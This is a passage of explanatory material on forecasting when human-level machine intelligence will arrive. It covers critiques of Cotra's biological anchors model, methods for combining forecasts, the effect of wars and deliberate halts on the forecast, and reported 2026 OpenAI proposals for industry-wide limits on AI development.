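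Cotra's biological anchors model gives a numerical forecast but rules out little. Its estimates of the computation required span about 17 orders of magnitude, so no single arrival date this century would contradict it. Its inputs are easier to check than its forecast. Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed, so the original dates are too late. This error makes the model less reliable for predicting the year of arrival, but it can still provide a rough latest date.

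CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of teaching material from a French AI safety centre, reports a criticism of Cotra's model based on a reference class of past forecasts. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. The novelist Vernor Vinge gave a 30-year deadline in 1993, and the median in Cotra's 2020 forecast was also about 30 years away. Yudkowsky pointed out the resemblance, although he is very critical of reference classes. It is weak evidence against the model because it gives no reason to think the computing estimates are wrong, and Cotra's revised median in 2022 was only 18 years away.

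When a trend and a structural argument disagree, it helps to ask whether the argument identifies something that will change during the forecast. One such change is that companies will reach the limit on spending. They have not reached it yet, so the trend does not reflect it, and the argument should override the trend after about 2030. Diminishing returns to research, however, have been operating throughout the record, so the trend already includes their effect so far. Anyone who uses them to predict a slowdown has to explain why they are about to get worse. The same applies to optimistic arguments. AI that does research could speed up progress beyond the trend, but the recent part of the trend already includes whatever help AI has given.

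### Combining the estimates

Even after these tests, a forecaster is usually left with several estimates that deserve some weight. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average of the distributions, called a mixture. If the models get a weight of *w*, the combined probability by any year is

*w* × (probability from the models) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate)

The weight *w* is roughly the forecaster's confidence that the models are the right way to think about the problem. For 2100, the models give 90% and the base rate is 17%, so the weighted average reaches 50% when 0.17 + 0.73*w* = 0.5, or when *w* is about 45%.

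A mixture of forecasts keeps the disagreement between its parts, which summaries often hide. CeSIA gives an example in which one method suggests three to four years between breakthroughs and another suggests one and a half to two, and says a combined model might predict two to three years with wider error bars. A true mixture would have two peaks and very little probability in the gap between them, even though its average falls there. Similarly, a mixture that combines a slow base rate with forecasts of early AI arrival may give high probabilities to the 2030s and to "not this century", with less in between. Its median can then be a year that is not especially likely under either method.

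The main alternative is to convert each probability to odds, take a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 17% is about 0.2 to 1.

| Weight on the models | Mixture | Averaged odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 45% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 75% | 72% | 78% |

The two methods give similar answers here because neither estimate is extreme. If the base rate were 1%, a mixture with equal weights would give 46%, while averaging the odds would give only 23%. Averaging odds makes sense when each source is an imperfect reading of much the same evidence and its confidence is meaningful. A mixture is safer when one source may be wrong, because no single source can bring the answer close to zero. A mixture seems to fit this case better, since a reference class or a computing model could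 easily be the wrong tool.

The answer also depends on the estimates themselves. The next table shows how much weight the models must be given for a mixture to reach a probability of one half.

| Base rate by 2100 | If the models give 80% | If the models give 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 53% |
| 17% | 52% | 45% |
| 35% | 33% | 27% |

Averaging forecasts gives the wrong answer when the sources have independent evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and separate evidence takes each of them to 80%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds of arrival by four, so the combined evidence multiplies them by 16, which gives 94%. If both had read the same evidence, the answer would still be 80%, and AI forecasts are usually closer to this case.

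Counting shared evidence several times can change the conclusion. Suppose four models each give 90% because they all extend the same few years of progress. A forecaster who weights the four models and the base rate equally ends up at 75%. Treating the models as one source, with half of the weight, gives 54%.

A similar mistake can occur when adjusting the 17% base rate, which deliberately ignores everything about current AI. One way to include that knowledge is to update the base rate, and evidence that favours arrival by a factor of five would raise it to about 50%. Another is to average the base rate with the models, and giving the models a weight of 45% would also produce about 50%. Someone who did both would get about 68%, but would count much of the same progress twice.

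### War, catastrophe and deliberate halts

Most of the models, and the survey question about HLMI, assume that research continues without a major disruption such as a large war, a catastrophe or an enforced halt. The probability of such an event is a guess, but even at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one over the 74 years to 2100 would be 1 − 0.997⁷⁴, or about 20%.

A disruption such as an unrelated war can prevent the arrival of human-level machine intelligence only if it comes first, so it matters less to someone who expects an early arrival. If the machines would otherwise arrive in 2035, the chance of a disruption before then is less than 3%. If they would arrive in 2090, it is about 17%. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 20% from the forecast or multiply it by 80%, whatever the expected date.

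The table starts from a 90% probability by 2100, spread as a constant yearly chance of about 3%.

| What might go wrong | Probability of arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| A certain ten-year interruption | 86% |
| A 0.3% yearly chance of a disruption that lasts past 2100 | 84% |
| A 20% chance of a halt just before arrival that lasts past 2100 | 72% |

The last two rows both involve a 20% chance of disruption, but a deliberate halt lowers the forecast three times as much as a war. A war can happen at any time, including after the machines exist. People who want to prevent human-level machine intelligence are most likely to act when it seems close, so a deliberate halt would nearly always come before arrival. A constant yearly chance is therefore a bad model of political decisions about AI.

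Very few disruptions would last until 2100. After a war that destroyed chip factories, companies could rebuild them within a decade or two, and governments have often paid for faster research during wars. A treaty would need governments to keep enforcing it for generations while the necessary computation became cheaper. The 0.3% in the table is for disruptions severe enough to block arrival for the rest of the century, and seems fairly high for that. With that allowance for the models, the weight they need to bring the mixture to one half rises from 45% to 49%. With the 20% chance of a lasting halt, it rises to 60%. (The base rate needs less correction, because the past projects behind it went through wars and funding crises too.)

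Until recently, the idea of deliberately delaying AI came mostly from outside critics. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in late November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a shared measure. AI companies would not cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI met a set standard. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve.

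These are proposals, and no agreement exists. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can raise ability without changing the score. Companies could comply with the limit and still make a lot of progress.

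OpenAI briefly paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost", but a pause that short hardly affects a forecast for 2100. Limits that loosen as safety improves would also delay development rather than permanently ban it, so they are more like the ten-year interruption in the table than the lasting halt.

A limit on how far AI may exceed people could delay human-level machine intelligence, even though such machines only have to match people. AI doesn't reach the human level at everything at once, as the contrast between its mathematics and its office work shows, so if the limit applied to its strongest abilities, companies might have to stop before the weakest ones caught up. A limit that applied only to systems that surpass people at nearly everything wouldn't take effect until after human-level machine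 intelligence had arrived.
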